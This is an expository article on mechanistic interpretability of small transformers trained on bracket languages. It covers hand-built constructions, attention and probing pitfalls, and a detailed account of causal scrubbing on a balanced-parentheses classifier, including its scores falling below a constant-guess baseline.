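# Mechanistic interpretability of small transformers trained on formal languages

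## Formal languages, transformers and what it means to reverse-engineer a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs: which quantities it computes, where it holds them and how later steps use them. The transformer is the type of network behind current large language models. Training adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, until the outputs are good, so researchers must work out afterwards what procedure those weights carry out. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and test the proposal. They single out testing as a weak point because researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

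Testing is hard with models of English or Chinese because nobody can fully state the rules they should have learned. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial languages with a few exact rules. These researchers know exactly what the task is, but they still have to work out how the network does it.

### Strings, automata and grammars

A formal language is a set of strings over a finite alphabet. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) gives the example of the alphabet {a, b}, with strings such as `ab`, `aabb` and `bbaba`. A language consists of the strings that its rules allow. There are usually infinitely many of these, so the language needs a finite description.

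A finite automaton is one such description. It has a fixed number of states and changes state according to each symbol it reads. An automaton for PARITY, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. The automaton passes through odd, odd, even, odd on `1011` and rejects it. It ends in "even" on `1001` and accepts it. The languages that finite automata recognise are called regular languages.

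A machine with finitely many states can distinguish only finitely many contexts, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out, but brackets nested to unlimited depth produce infinitely many. Describing them requires a context-free grammar, a set of rules that rewrite abstract symbols (nonterminals) into strings. For round and square brackets, the grammar in Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, amounts to three rules: X may become nothing, `(X)X`, or `[X]X`. To derive `([])`, rewrite X as `(X)X`, rewrite the inner X as `[X]X`, and erase the three remaining Xs. The steps form a tree, with the square pair inside the round one.

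A string alone does not determine its parse tree. For example, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) uses a grammar for two bracket types in which S can expand to SS, so `()()()` has two parse trees. Anyone who claims that a model has learned "the" parse tree has to specify which grammar they mean.

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. For example, `[()]` belongs to Dyck-2, but `([)]` does not. The usual way to check a string is with a stack, a list that changes only at its top end. The checker pushes each opening bracket onto the stack, and at each closing bracket it removes the top item and compares the types. Depth is the number of brackets opened and not yet closed. The top of the stack is the most recent of these, and it determines the only legal closing bracket.

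| Read so far | Stack, top at the right | Depth | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `([` | `([` | 2 | `]` |
| `([]` | `(` | 1 | `)` |
| `([])` | empty | 0 | none; the string may end |

The string `([)]` fails at its third symbol, a round closing bracket, because the bracket on top of the stack is square. Dyck-1, which has only one type of bracket, doesn't need a stack because a single counter recognises it, as *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) notes. With two types, a counter still gives the depth but doesn't record the order of the open brackets.

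Many of the experiments use a bounded version, Dyck-(k, D), in which the depth never exceeds D. The bound makes the number of possible stacks finite, so a finite automaton can in principle recognize the language. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, the automaton must distinguish 15 stacks. With eight types and a maximum depth of ten, as in Yao and colleagues' main experiment, there are about 1.2 billion, so a description by stack is far more useful than a list of states.

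### One string through a small transformer

Besides training networks, Yao and colleagues wrote by hand the weights of a two-layer transformer that predicts the next bracket in Dyck-(k, D). That network is convenient for explaining the parts of a transformer. The example here has two bracket types and a depth limit of two, and the network has read `([]` of the string `([])`. The example omits the start marker that the construction puts before every string, to keep the arithmetic short.

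A transformer first embeds each symbol as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the symbol and its position. In this network the vector holds the bracket's type, a bit for open or closed, the position as a fraction of the length (0.75 for the third of four symbols) and two empty slots. Each position keeps its own vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it.

Attention moves information between positions. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out the standard equations. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, which yields a query q, a key k and a value v. The score between positions i and j, and the head's output at position i, are

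$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the length of the key vectors and the weights α come from the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. A causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so no position can read ahead.

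In the first layer of the hand-built network, all queries and keys equal 1, so each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The values are +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. For the prefix "(()", the result at the third position is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3, which is the depth divided by the position.

The feed-forward layer and layer normalisation remove the unwanted division by position. A feed-forward layer applies a linear map to each position separately, sets negative numbers to zero, and applies a second linear map. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector and rescales the result to a standard length. Rescaling discards any common factor, because a vector and a third of that vector point in the same direction. Yao and colleagues use both parts to turn 1/3 into a point on a circle whose angle depends only on depth, about 18 degrees for depth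 one and 45 for depth two. They put this point in the two empty slots.

The second layer then finds the top of the stack. Its attention score adds a large term for equal depth, a bonus of 2 for opening brackets and a small bonus for later positions. For the third symbol, `]`, the scores are 82.25 for `(`, about 74.05 for `[` and 80.75 for `]` itself. This construction omits the division by √d. Yao and colleagues assume the head puts all its weight on the highest score, an idealisation called hard attention. An ordinary softmax over these scores would give `(` about 82% of the weight and leave most of the rest on `]`. Either way, the value vector of `(` reaches the third position and carries the bracket's type.

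A last feed-forward layer combines the depth and the retrieved bracket type. The depth is one and the limit is two, so either opening bracket is legal. The retrieved type is round, so `)` is the only legal closing bracket. The output layer converts the final vector into one score per symbol, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network recomputes the top of the stack at every position instead of storing a stack.

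### Recognising a string and predicting its next symbol

That network is a predictor, whereas a recogniser takes a whole string and labels it as in the language or not. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's (2026) survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, recognisers are usually encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, and predictors are decoders, which have the causal mask.

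For prediction, Yao and colleagues say that a model generates a language if, for some threshold above zero, the language consists of exactly those strings in which the model gives every symbol at least that probability. The model does not have to get the symbols' frequencies right. They score their models on closing brackets because the next symbol is partly random. An opening bracket is nearly always possible, so even a perfect model cannot guess the next symbol every time.

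*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) distinguishes these two objectives from a third, which is to predict for every symbol whether it may legally come next. After `([` in Dyck-2, `(`, `[` and `]` are legal, but `)` and the end of the string are not. These labels give the model more information than ordinary text does, because they cover continuations that the training data may never contain.

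The training objective matters for interpretation because it determines what a model needs to compute. A model that predicts the next symbol in Dyck-2 needs the top of the stack wherever a closing bracket could follow. A recogniser only needs to classify the string once, at the end, but it also needs negative examples in training, and a poor choice of these can let the model succeed with a simpler rule. If every unbalanced string in the training set has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, a model that only compares the two totals will classify the training set perfectly but also accept `)(`.

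### What the tools can show

An attention pattern shows where each position takes information from, but not what the value vectors carry or what later layers do with it. In the hand-built network, the second layer's pattern looks like an explanation because the third symbol reads from the unclosed bracket, but the counting happens in the first layer, where attention is uniform. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which attention patterns misled the people interpreting them.

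The weights are better evidence in one respect. They are the same for every input, so a conclusion drawn from them also covers untested strings. But it is hard to find the right units to analyze, because single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) use models trained on bounded Dyck languages to argue that inspecting one head or matrix in isolation can mislead, because very different solutions perform equally well.

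A probe is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to read a chosen variable, such as depth, from the activations, the vectors a network computes while it runs. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in readable form. Sharkey and colleagues say that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. In bracket sequences, for example, every symbol changes the depth by exactly one, so the depth and the position number are always both odd or both even. If the position encoding distinguishes odd from even, a probe can therefore tell from the embedding whether the depth is odd, before any layer has counted the brackets.

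Interventions go further, since they change the computation and measure the effect. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its output to zero. If the model then makes errors on closing brackets, the component was needed, but its role is still unknown. The rest of the network may also never have received a vector of zeros during training, in which case some of the errors come from the unfamiliar input. Sharkey and colleagues raise this problem for perturbation methods in general.

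Activation patching avoids some of that by using values from a real run. Suppose a researcher runs a model on `((`, copies one head's output at the last position, and pastes it into a run on `([`. If the preferred closing bracket changes from `]` to `)`, that output carries the type of the stack top. The experiment doesn't test whether the output carries depth, because both strings have a depth of two. Similarly, Sharkey and colleagues note that patching between prompts about Italy and France can locate what separates Rome from Paris, but not the shared fact that the answer is a city. A test of depth needs another pair, such as `()(` and `(((`, which have the same length and stack top but depths of one and three. Path patching is a narrower version that changes only what one component passes to one other component.

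### Why formal languages help

Such pairs are easier to choose in a formal language than in English. Depth, stack top and automaton state have exact definitions, so a researcher can compute them for any string. The researcher can also generate as many strings as an experiment needs, including pairs that differ in only one variable. The language's rules determine the correct output after any change.

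Testing on longer and deeper strings than those in training can reveal differences between models that look equivalent on ordinary test data. Yao and colleagues trained transformers on Dyck-(8, 10) with strings of up to 700 symbols and compared three ways of encoding position: sine and cosine waves, a learned vector for each position, and a single number proportional to the position. On new strings of the training lengths, all three reached near-perfect accuracy with two or more layers. On strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols, only the models using the single number still performed well. The learned vectors for the positions beyond 700 were untrained, and the model had never seen the sine and cosine encodings of those positions.

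However, knowing the language exactly does not reveal which variables a particular model uses, because one language can have several correct algorithms. Yao and colleagues give a second construction, a recogniser with D + 1 layers, that never represents depth, so an explanation that fits one construction would be false of the other. In each layer before the last, a bracket attends to the nearest unmatched symbol on either side, and pairs that fit are marked as matched. On `([])`, the square brackets are matched in the first layer. In the second, the round brackets ignore them and attend to each other. The final layer checks that nothing is left unmatched or mismatched.

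### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no hard-attention transformer of fixed size can recognise PARITY or unbounded Dyck (even with one bracket type) when strings can be arbitrarily long. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that the attention heads attend to them. The output then depends on a bounded number of the remaining symbols, however long the string is. PARITY depends on every bit, so the network must fail. For Dyck, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string all opening brackets and the last fifth all closing brackets. The middle still determines whether the string is balanced, but most of it has no effect on the network's output.

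The result is weaker for softmax attention, the kind used in practice. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final activation by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, so on long inputs a smooth output function cannot respond sharply to a single symbol. Hahn shows that cross-entropy, which measures how good the predicted probabilities are, tends to chance level for PARITY and stays a fixed distance from the optimum for Dyck-2. Hahn does not prove limits on accuracy, and says that doing so would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

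Yao and colleagues give two constructions for Dyck-(k, D), which limits bracket nesting to depth D. They prove that for any k and D, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise the language, and that two layers are enough to generate it, provided that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the string length. Hahn's smoothness argument does not rule out their two-layer network because layer normalisation can amplify small differences. Many of the theorems depend on details of this kind. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that softmax encoders with a fixed number of bits recognise only languages in a circuit class too weak to compute majority.

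Neither kind of theorem describes a trained model. Hahn's limits concern strings of unbounded length, so a network may still do well on every length tested. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) reports that transformers learned some regular languages from examples in the prompt better than recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, despite theoretical results that rule out exact recognition of such languages in general. A proof that suitable weights exist also does not show that training finds them. Yao and colleagues treat existence and learnability as separate questions, and they warn that an extension of their construction to unbounded depth may be hard to learn in practice. Their trained two-layer models reached near-perfect accuracy on brackets of bounded depth, which is evidence that training found some solution but does not show whether that solution counts depth,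 cancels pairs or does something nobody has described.

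## A balanced-parentheses classifier tested by causal scrubbing

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argued that a trained bracket classifier counts brackets from right to left. They had reached this description in earlier, unpublished work by analysing the model by hand. The 2022 study stated the description precisely and measured how much of the model's performance it explained. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where the team worked, also published a shorter version, *Causal Scrubbing*.

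The model is a recogniser with three layers, two attention heads per layer and no causal mask, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The input is a start marker, up to 40 parentheses of a single type, and an end marker. The output layer uses only the vector at the start marker (position 0), so any information about the string that affects the output must reach that position.

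About 92% of the 100,000 training strings were random strings of even length, with enough balanced ones added to make up about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and difficult strings that other models had mislabeled. Chan and colleagues tested their explanation only on the random strings, where the model labels 99.99% correctly. The model did poorly on the difficult ones, and the team thought it would be easier to explain something the model does well.

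### The proposed algorithm

Let $p_i$ be the share of opening parentheses among all the parentheses from position $i$ to the end of the string. A string of $n$ parentheses is balanced exactly when

$$p_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad p_i \le \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n.$$

The condition on $p_1$ is the equal-count test, which requires the whole string to have as many openers as closers. The condition on every $p_i$ is the suffix test. If a suffix contains more openers than closers, at least one of those openers is unmatched.

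The string `())(` shows why the model needs the suffix test. It has two openers and two closers and begins with an opener, but it isn't balanced.

| Starting position | Suffix | Share of openers | At most one half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `(` | 1 | no |
| 3 | `)(` | 1/2 | yes |
| 2 | `))(` | 1/3 | yes |
| 1 | `())(` | 1/2 | yes |

Only the last suffix, a lone opener, gives the string away.

Chan and colleagues add a check that the string begins with an opener. The check is logically redundant because if a string has equal counts and begins with a closer, the remaining $n-1$ symbols contain all $n/2$ openers, which is more than half, so the suffix test at position 2 already rejects it. They report that the model makes the check anyway, in the same components that compare the counts. This finding is about one trained model, and others may solve the task differently.

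### Where the network carries it out

The numbering of layers and heads starts at zero, so head 0.0 is the first head of the first layer. At each position it attends roughly equally to that position and all later ones. What it adds to the residual stream for an opener points in almost exactly the opposite direction to what it adds for a closer (the cosine similarity is −0.995, where −1 would mean exactly opposite). Its output at position $i$ is therefore close to

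$$\phi(p_i) = (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{open}} - \bar h_{\text{close}}}{2},$$

where the two $\bar h$ vectors are its average contributions for openers and closers. The output is zero when the suffix has equal numbers of both. It points in the opener direction when openers are in the majority and in the closer direction when they are not. The factor $2p_i - 1$ equals openers minus closers, divided by the length of the suffix. That is the quantity that the first layer of Yao and colleagues' hand-built network computes, except that their network reads from the left.

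The feed-forward blocks in the first two layers then turn these shares into yes-or-no results. At every position, they compute whether the suffix starting there passes. At position 1, they also compute whether the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opener. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result at position 1 to the start marker. Head 2.1 checks all positions for a failed suffix and also writes its result to the start marker.

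On `())(`, heads 1.0 and 2.0 should push the output towards "balanced", because the string passes both parts of their test. Head 2.1 should detect the failure at position 4 and push the output towards "unbalanced".

The researchers already knew this picture was imperfect. They had estimated how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 each move the final answer by combining a head's output on one string with the rest of the residual stream from random other strings. The results were as expected for balanced strings and for strings that failed only the count or first-symbol check. But on about half of the strings that failed only the suffix test, head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced", even though these strings passed the test it was supposed to perform. Head 2.1 sometimes pushed towards "balanced" on strings that failed every test.

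### How causal scrubbing works

Ablating head 2.1 could show that the model depends on it, but not that the model depends on it for the suffix test. Causal scrubbing tests claims about what a component's output represents. If the claim is right, a researcher should be able to replace the component's output on one string with its output on another string that agrees on the claimed feature, and the model should perform just as well.

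The researcher begins by writing the hypothesis as a pair of graphs. One graph contains the model's computations, grouped as coarsely as the hypothesis allows. The other contains simple features of the string, such as "equal counts", each mapped to a node in the first graph. For the first hypothesis about the parentheses classifier, five model nodes are enough: heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1, a node for everything else that feeds the final vector at the start marker, and the output.

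The next step is to unfold the model into a tree. In the ordinary network, heads 2.0 and 2.1 work on the same string and share the results of the earlier layers. In the tree, every path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input and the earlier layers. If every branch receives the same string, the tree gives the same answer as the model, but the researcher can also give each branch a different string.

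An algorithm chooses these strings by drawing a reference string from the dataset and working backwards from the output. For each node with an assigned feature, it picks a random string that agrees with the current one on that feature. If the hypothesis also describes the nodes feeding into that node, the algorithm repeats the procedure for them, starting from the string just picked. For branches that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, it draws a random string without any condition.

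Here is one such draw for the hypothesis that heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts and head 2.1 applies the suffix test. The reference string, `(())`, is balanced.

| Branch | String it receives | Condition on the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | `)(()` | equal counts |
| Head 2.0 | `()()` | equal counts |
| Head 2.1 | `()))` | every suffix passes |
| Everything else | `((((` | none |

The model combines the results of these four branches, three of which hold unbalanced strings. The researcher then scores its answer against the label of the reference string, `(())`, which the model never processes. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should still be "balanced". Chan and colleagues made 2,000 such draws for each version of their hypothesis.

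Like activation patching, the method uses only values from real runs. Replacing activations with zeros or averages can give the rest of the network unfamiliar inputs, and Chan and colleagues object that it also removes variation that later parts may rely on. They give the example of a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches components off during training. Such a model may normally use one module but have learned to use a spare when that module outputs zero. Zeroing the module would then make it look useless, whereas replacing its output with its output on another string would show that the model depends on it.

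### The measure and its two baselines

The loss on one string is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The unaltered model's average is 0.0003. For the opposite extreme, the researchers shuffled the labels, which corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's answers have nothing to do with its inputs. That gave a loss of 4.30 and an accuracy of 61%. They place every other result between these two:

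$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

A perfect hypothesis scores 100%. The loss at the lower baseline is so high because the model is extremely confident. With shuffled labels it is wrong on about 39% of strings, so an average loss of 4.30 means a loss of about 11 on each wrong answer, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of roughly one in 60,000.

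### Two heads that compare the counts

The first hypothesis, from the example above, recovered 88% of the loss. The average loss was 1.31 on balanced strings and 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The example's string `)(()` may explain the difference. It has equal counts, so the algorithm may give it to head 1.0 when the reference is balanced. If head 1.0 also detects the closer at the front, it will push the answer towards "unbalanced".

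Chan and colleagues then added the first-symbol check to the feature for heads 1.0 and 2.0, which rules out that draw. The score rose to 93%, mostly because the loss on balanced strings fell to 0.65. This improvement would be expected if the two heads respond to the first symbol.

So far, the hypothesis had covered the two heads' output but not their input. The next version traced that input to the output of head 0.0 at position 1 and the embedding of the first parenthesis. Each source was now computed from a separate string. The string for head 0.0 had to give the same result on the combined test of counts and first symbol, while the string for the embedding only had to begin with the right symbol and could have any counts. The score fell back to 88%.

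As a control, the researchers kept everything else the same and gave head 0.0 a completely random string on these paths. This recovered 84%, compared with 88% before. They reasonably take the gap as evidence that head 0.0 matters here, but the gap is small, so most of the 88% doesn't depend on the route through head 0.0 being right. Part of the remaining loss may come from a path that the hypothesis leaves out. The team had some early evidence that head 1.1 detects certain failed suffixes and passes this information to head 2.0 via position 1. This would also help explain why head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" on strings that should have passed its test.

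In a further refinement, the researchers tested the formula for $\phi$ by splitting head 0.0's output into the part the formula predicts and a remainder, then swapping the remainders freely between strings. The score stayed at 88%, so the single direction seems to carry what the later heads use. The result is weaker evidence about whether head 0.0 computes exactly the right share for each string because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an error in that share would already have lowered the score in the previous experiment.

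### One head that checks every suffix

For head 2.1, the researchers returned to the 93% version and split the head's input by position. They used a separate string for each position, which had to match the string originally chosen for head 2.1 on whether the suffix starting at that position passes. This version recovered 77%. Nearly all the loss came from balanced strings, where it averaged 3.61.

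This is a severe test because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position. A string of 40 parentheses involves about 40 independent draws, and a single draw that the head registers as a failure is enough to make the model answer "unbalanced". If 2% of the permitted draws at each position had this effect, more than half of the full-length balanced strings would contain at least one ($1 - 0.98^{40} \approx 0.55$). The researchers found that the head picks up signs of imbalance at positions where the suffix passes. A small mismatch between the claimed feature and the real one can therefore make the model misclassify many balanced strings.

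One source of the mismatch was head 0.0, which also gives some attention to the symbols before its current position. Chan and colleagues replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted share,

$$p_{\text{adj},i} = b\,p_{\text{prefix}} + (1-b)\,p_{\text{suffix}},$$

where $b$ is the fraction of attention that goes to the earlier symbols. They estimated $b$ from the attention pattern for each position and string length. It is zero at position 1, where there is no prefix, and everywhere else it is less than the prefix's share of the string's length.

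The adjusted test is a different feature, but it still leads to correct answers. Take position 4 of `())(`. The prefix `())` has one opener in three and the suffix is a single opener, so the adjusted share is $b/3 + (1-b) = 1 - 2b/3$. This is more than one half whenever $b$ is below 3/4, which is the prefix's share of the string's length. For every string with equal counts, the adjusted test fails exactly where the ordinary one does. The two tests can disagree when the counts are unequal, but such strings fail the count test anyway.

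Using the adjusted share raised the score from 77% to 84%. The ordinary test had allowed sampling from strings where the suffix at that position passes but the part before it is mostly opening parentheses. Head 2.1 treats many of these strings as failures, and the adjusted test excludes them.

Chan and colleagues further split the input at each position into the contributions of the earlier layers and drew a separate string for each contribution. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and should score the same or lower, but the score without the adjusted share rose from 77% to 84%. They concluded that the independent draws had diluted unwanted signals of imbalance that a single string would have kept intact, so they do not count the rise as a real improvement. They suggest letting an adversary require certain contributions to come from the same string whenever the hypothesis allows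 it, which would have brought the score back to 77% here.

Finally, the team combined the account of heads 1.0 and 2.0, including the formula for $\phi$, with the position-by-position account of head 2.1 and its adjusted share. According to Redwood Research, one run of this version can mix 51 different strings, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. The combined version recovered 72%, and its loss of 1.22 is roughly the sum of the losses from the two halves, 0.53 and 0.68.

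### Worse than a constant guess

A score of 72% sounds like a mostly successful explanation. In the comments under the published results, one of the authors drew attention to an awkward comparison. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573.$$

That is less than half of 1.22. The table shows the constant guess on the same scale as the main experiments. The guess's score comes from the formula above, and its accuracy is that of always answering "unbalanced".

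| Version | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare counts, head 2.1 checks suffixes | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same with the first-symbol check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| With the route through head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| **Constant guess** | **0.573** | **87%** | **74%** |
| Head 2.1 divided by position, adjusted share | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
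| Head 2.1 divided by position, ordinary share | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Full account | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A constant guess, which explains nothing, would recover 87%, so most of the scale does little to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Only the version with the first-symbol check scores clearly above this baseline, and every version that divides head 2.1's input by position scores below it.

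The author who raised the problem also defended the result. Every part of a scrubbed model runs on real strings, so its answers are as confident as the original's. A few confident wrong answers therefore dominate its average loss, while a constant guess never incurs such large losses. The author expected a simple linear recalibration of the scrubbed model's outputs to bring the loss well below 0.573, and conceded that the write-up should have included the comparison. A reader replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without a very extensive justification.

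The accuracies give the defence some support. The full account gets 82% of the labels right, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced", so its outputs contain information about the string. It is hard to say how much, because the comment gives no measured result for the recalibrated model. The researchers used the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the model gives its particular confident answers, but that baseline is a poor test of whether an explanation is good enough.

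The team came to share some of these doubts. A few months after publication, one of the authors commented under Redwood Research's post that he had been substantially mistaken in thinking he knew what "loss explained" meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation that scored around 95% basically correct, but he regarded the actual explanations as partially correct, with no settled way to say how good that is. In a later review, co-author Buck Shlegeris described the core contribution as negative results, which helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research. He thought few others had adopted the method because it is tedious to implement and makes explanations look bad. Someone who replied partly disagreed and listed several small models on which people had used the method with decent success, including one for modular arithmetic whose explanation held up well.

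### Why a nearly right feature passes

The first hypothesis scored 88% even though it left out the first symbol and so was wrong about heads 1.0 and 2.0. Chan and colleagues say that nobody could have told from the score alone that something was missing. They knew from their earlier plots of each head's effect.

Suppose a head detects one feature but the hypothesis names another. A swap can hurt the model's performance only when the new string matches the old one on the named feature but differs on the one the head detects. If the two features nearly always occur together in the dataset, such strings are rare, and the average loss hardly changes. If they always occur together, both hypotheses permit the same swaps, and more sampling cannot distinguish them.

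Replacing the ordinary share with the adjusted one had different effects in the two versions of the suffix test. When head 2.1 received one whole string, the loss changed from 0.30 to 0.33, which the researchers did not consider a significant difference. When each position received its own string, the score improved by seven points. The features were equally correlated in both versions, but with 40 draws instead of one, their rare disagreements were much more likely to affect the result.

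Averages can also hide larger errors. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* applied the method to artificial graphs whose true structure was known. It reports that the method identified correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong many incorrect ones were, but that some false hypotheses recovered the full loss. This happened when the swaps made the model better on some inputs and worse on others, and the two effects cancelled.

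Better sampling from the same dataset can't separate perfectly correlated features. That requires strings on which the features differ, and the random test strings may contain none. The difficult strings that Chan and colleagues set aside might have included some, but using them would have meant explaining a model that often gets them wrong. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann et al. (2024) studied the same kind of problem through observation. They gave small transformers a balanced-parentheses task with an ambiguous rule and found that attention patterns could predict how the models behaved on strings unlike those in training.

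## Attention patterns in models of bounded bracket languages

When a language has more than one type of bracket, a model needs to know which bracket is at the top of the stack to predict the closing one. If an attention head reads from exactly that position, a researcher may well conclude that the model has learned to imitate a stack.

### Heads that attend to the top of the stack

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) reported heads of this kind in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* They trained causally masked transformers with two layers and four heads per layer on Dyck-1 to Dyck-4. At every position the model had to predict the set of brackets that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every set was right. The training strings had 2 to 50 symbols, and the test strings had 76 to 126.

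In the second layer, each symbol attended almost entirely to a single earlier symbol or to itself. In `([])`, for example, the `]` attended to `(`, which is at the top of the stack once `[` is closed. When no bracket was left open, the last symbol attended to a start marker, which Ebrahimi and colleagues regard as representing an empty stack.

To measure how common this was, they also ran an actual stack on each string and checked whether, at every closing bracket except those that empty the stack, at least one head put its largest attention weight on the stack top. Models with the start marker passed this check on all strings of the training lengths and on most longer ones. Between lengths 50 and 100, the pass rate and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9 or higher. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both fall as strings get longer, and any other measure that falls with length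 would also correlate with accuracy.

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a second group of models without the start marker. These did much worse on long strings.

| Model | Dyck-2, 76–100 symbols | Dyck-2, 102–126 symbols | Dyck-4, 76–100 symbols | Dyck-4, 102–126 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With start marker | 93% | 59% | 94% | 72% |
| Without start marker | 15% | almost 0% | 43% | 9% |

On Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 symbols, however, the models without the start marker were almost perfectly accurate but almost never passed the stack check. They predicted the right brackets at the training lengths without a head that follows the stack top. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the comparison to explain why the start marker helps on longer strings. The comparison also shows that accuracy at the training lengths is not evidence of stack-like attention.

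Yao and colleagues designed the second layer of their network to attend to the stack top, and they proposed this construction as an explanation of what Ebrahimi and colleagues had seen in trained networks. They also used it to explain why the pattern becomes less regular at greater depths. Their network represents each depth as a point on a circle, and they expected such an encoding to be hard to learn when depth has no limit. But the resemblance is between one attention pattern in each kind of network, and the stack check doesn't show whether the trained network's first layer counts depth or what information its strong attention links carry.

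### A solution with uniform attention

Wen and colleagues call a method myopic if it tries to explain a model from a single part, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix. To find out how much a single part must reveal about the model, they studied two-layer networks with a first layer they call minimal. At each position, this layer's output depends only on the bracket's type, whether it opens or closes, and its depth. The first layer of Yao and colleagues' network is similar, but it also passes on the position.

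That network needs the position because several opening brackets may have the same depth, and its second layer has to select the latest one. Without positions, a network can solve the problem by making closed pairs cancel. Suppose the value vector of an opening bracket identifies its type and depth, and the value vector of its closing partner is the negative of that vector. If the network adds up the value vectors of every token so far, each closed pair contributes zero and only the unclosed brackets remain in the sum.

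In the prefix `([]`, **r** denotes the vector for a round bracket at depth one and **s** the vector for a square bracket at depth two. Network A in the table attends equally to all three symbols. Network B gives closing brackets eight times as much attention weight as opening ones, and its value vectors for closing brackets are one-eighth as long.

| Symbol | Depth after it | A: attention | A: value | B: attention | B: value |
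|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1/3 | **r** | 1/10 | **r** |
| `[` | 2 | 1/3 | **s** | 1/10 | **s** |
| `]` | 1 | 1/3 | −**s** | 8/10 | −**s**/8 |
| Weighted sum | | | **r**/3 | | **r**/10 |

Both sums point in the direction of **r**, and layer normalisation removes the difference in their lengths. The residual stream at the last position also holds the current depth, which is one. The feed-forward layer can therefore use the round bracket stored for depth one to predict `)`. With longer strings, the sum contains one vector for each unclosed bracket, so a single position holds the whole stack.

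Network A's attention pattern would be the same for any string of three symbols, so it can't be used to tell how the brackets are nested. Network B's pattern is misleading. A researcher who saw 80% of the attention on `]` might think that the model relies mainly on a bracket that no longer matters, but the weight is that high only to compensate for a short value vector.

This kind of cancellation also occurs in trained models, for example in head 0.0 of Chan and colleagues' parentheses classifier. They found it by examining both what the head writes and where it attends.

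### Why matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with a minimal first layer must cancel matched pairs to predict optimally on strings of any length. Their argument resembles the pumping lemma, which states that every sufficiently long string in a regular language contains a stretch that one can repeat any number of times without leaving the language. For brackets, the stretch is a matched pair. Inserting `[]` into a prefix leaves the stack unchanged, as long as the depth limit allows the insertion.

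The prefixes `([]` and `[[]` both end in `]` at depth one, so a minimal first layer produces the same vector at the last position. But the legal closing bracket is `)` after `([]` and `]` after `[[]`. The network can predict the correct closing bracket only if its second layer picks up information about the unmatched opening bracket.

Now insert *n* further copies of `[]` into each prefix, directly after its first symbol. Let $a_o$ and $a_c$ be the exponentiated attention scores that the last position gives to an inserted `[` and an inserted `]`, and let $v_o$ and $v_c$ be their value vectors. The output of the attention head is then proportional to

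$$S + n\,(a_o v_o + a_c v_c),$$

where $S$ is the contribution of the original prefix. Softmax divides this by the total weight, but layer normalisation discards any common factor, so only the direction matters.

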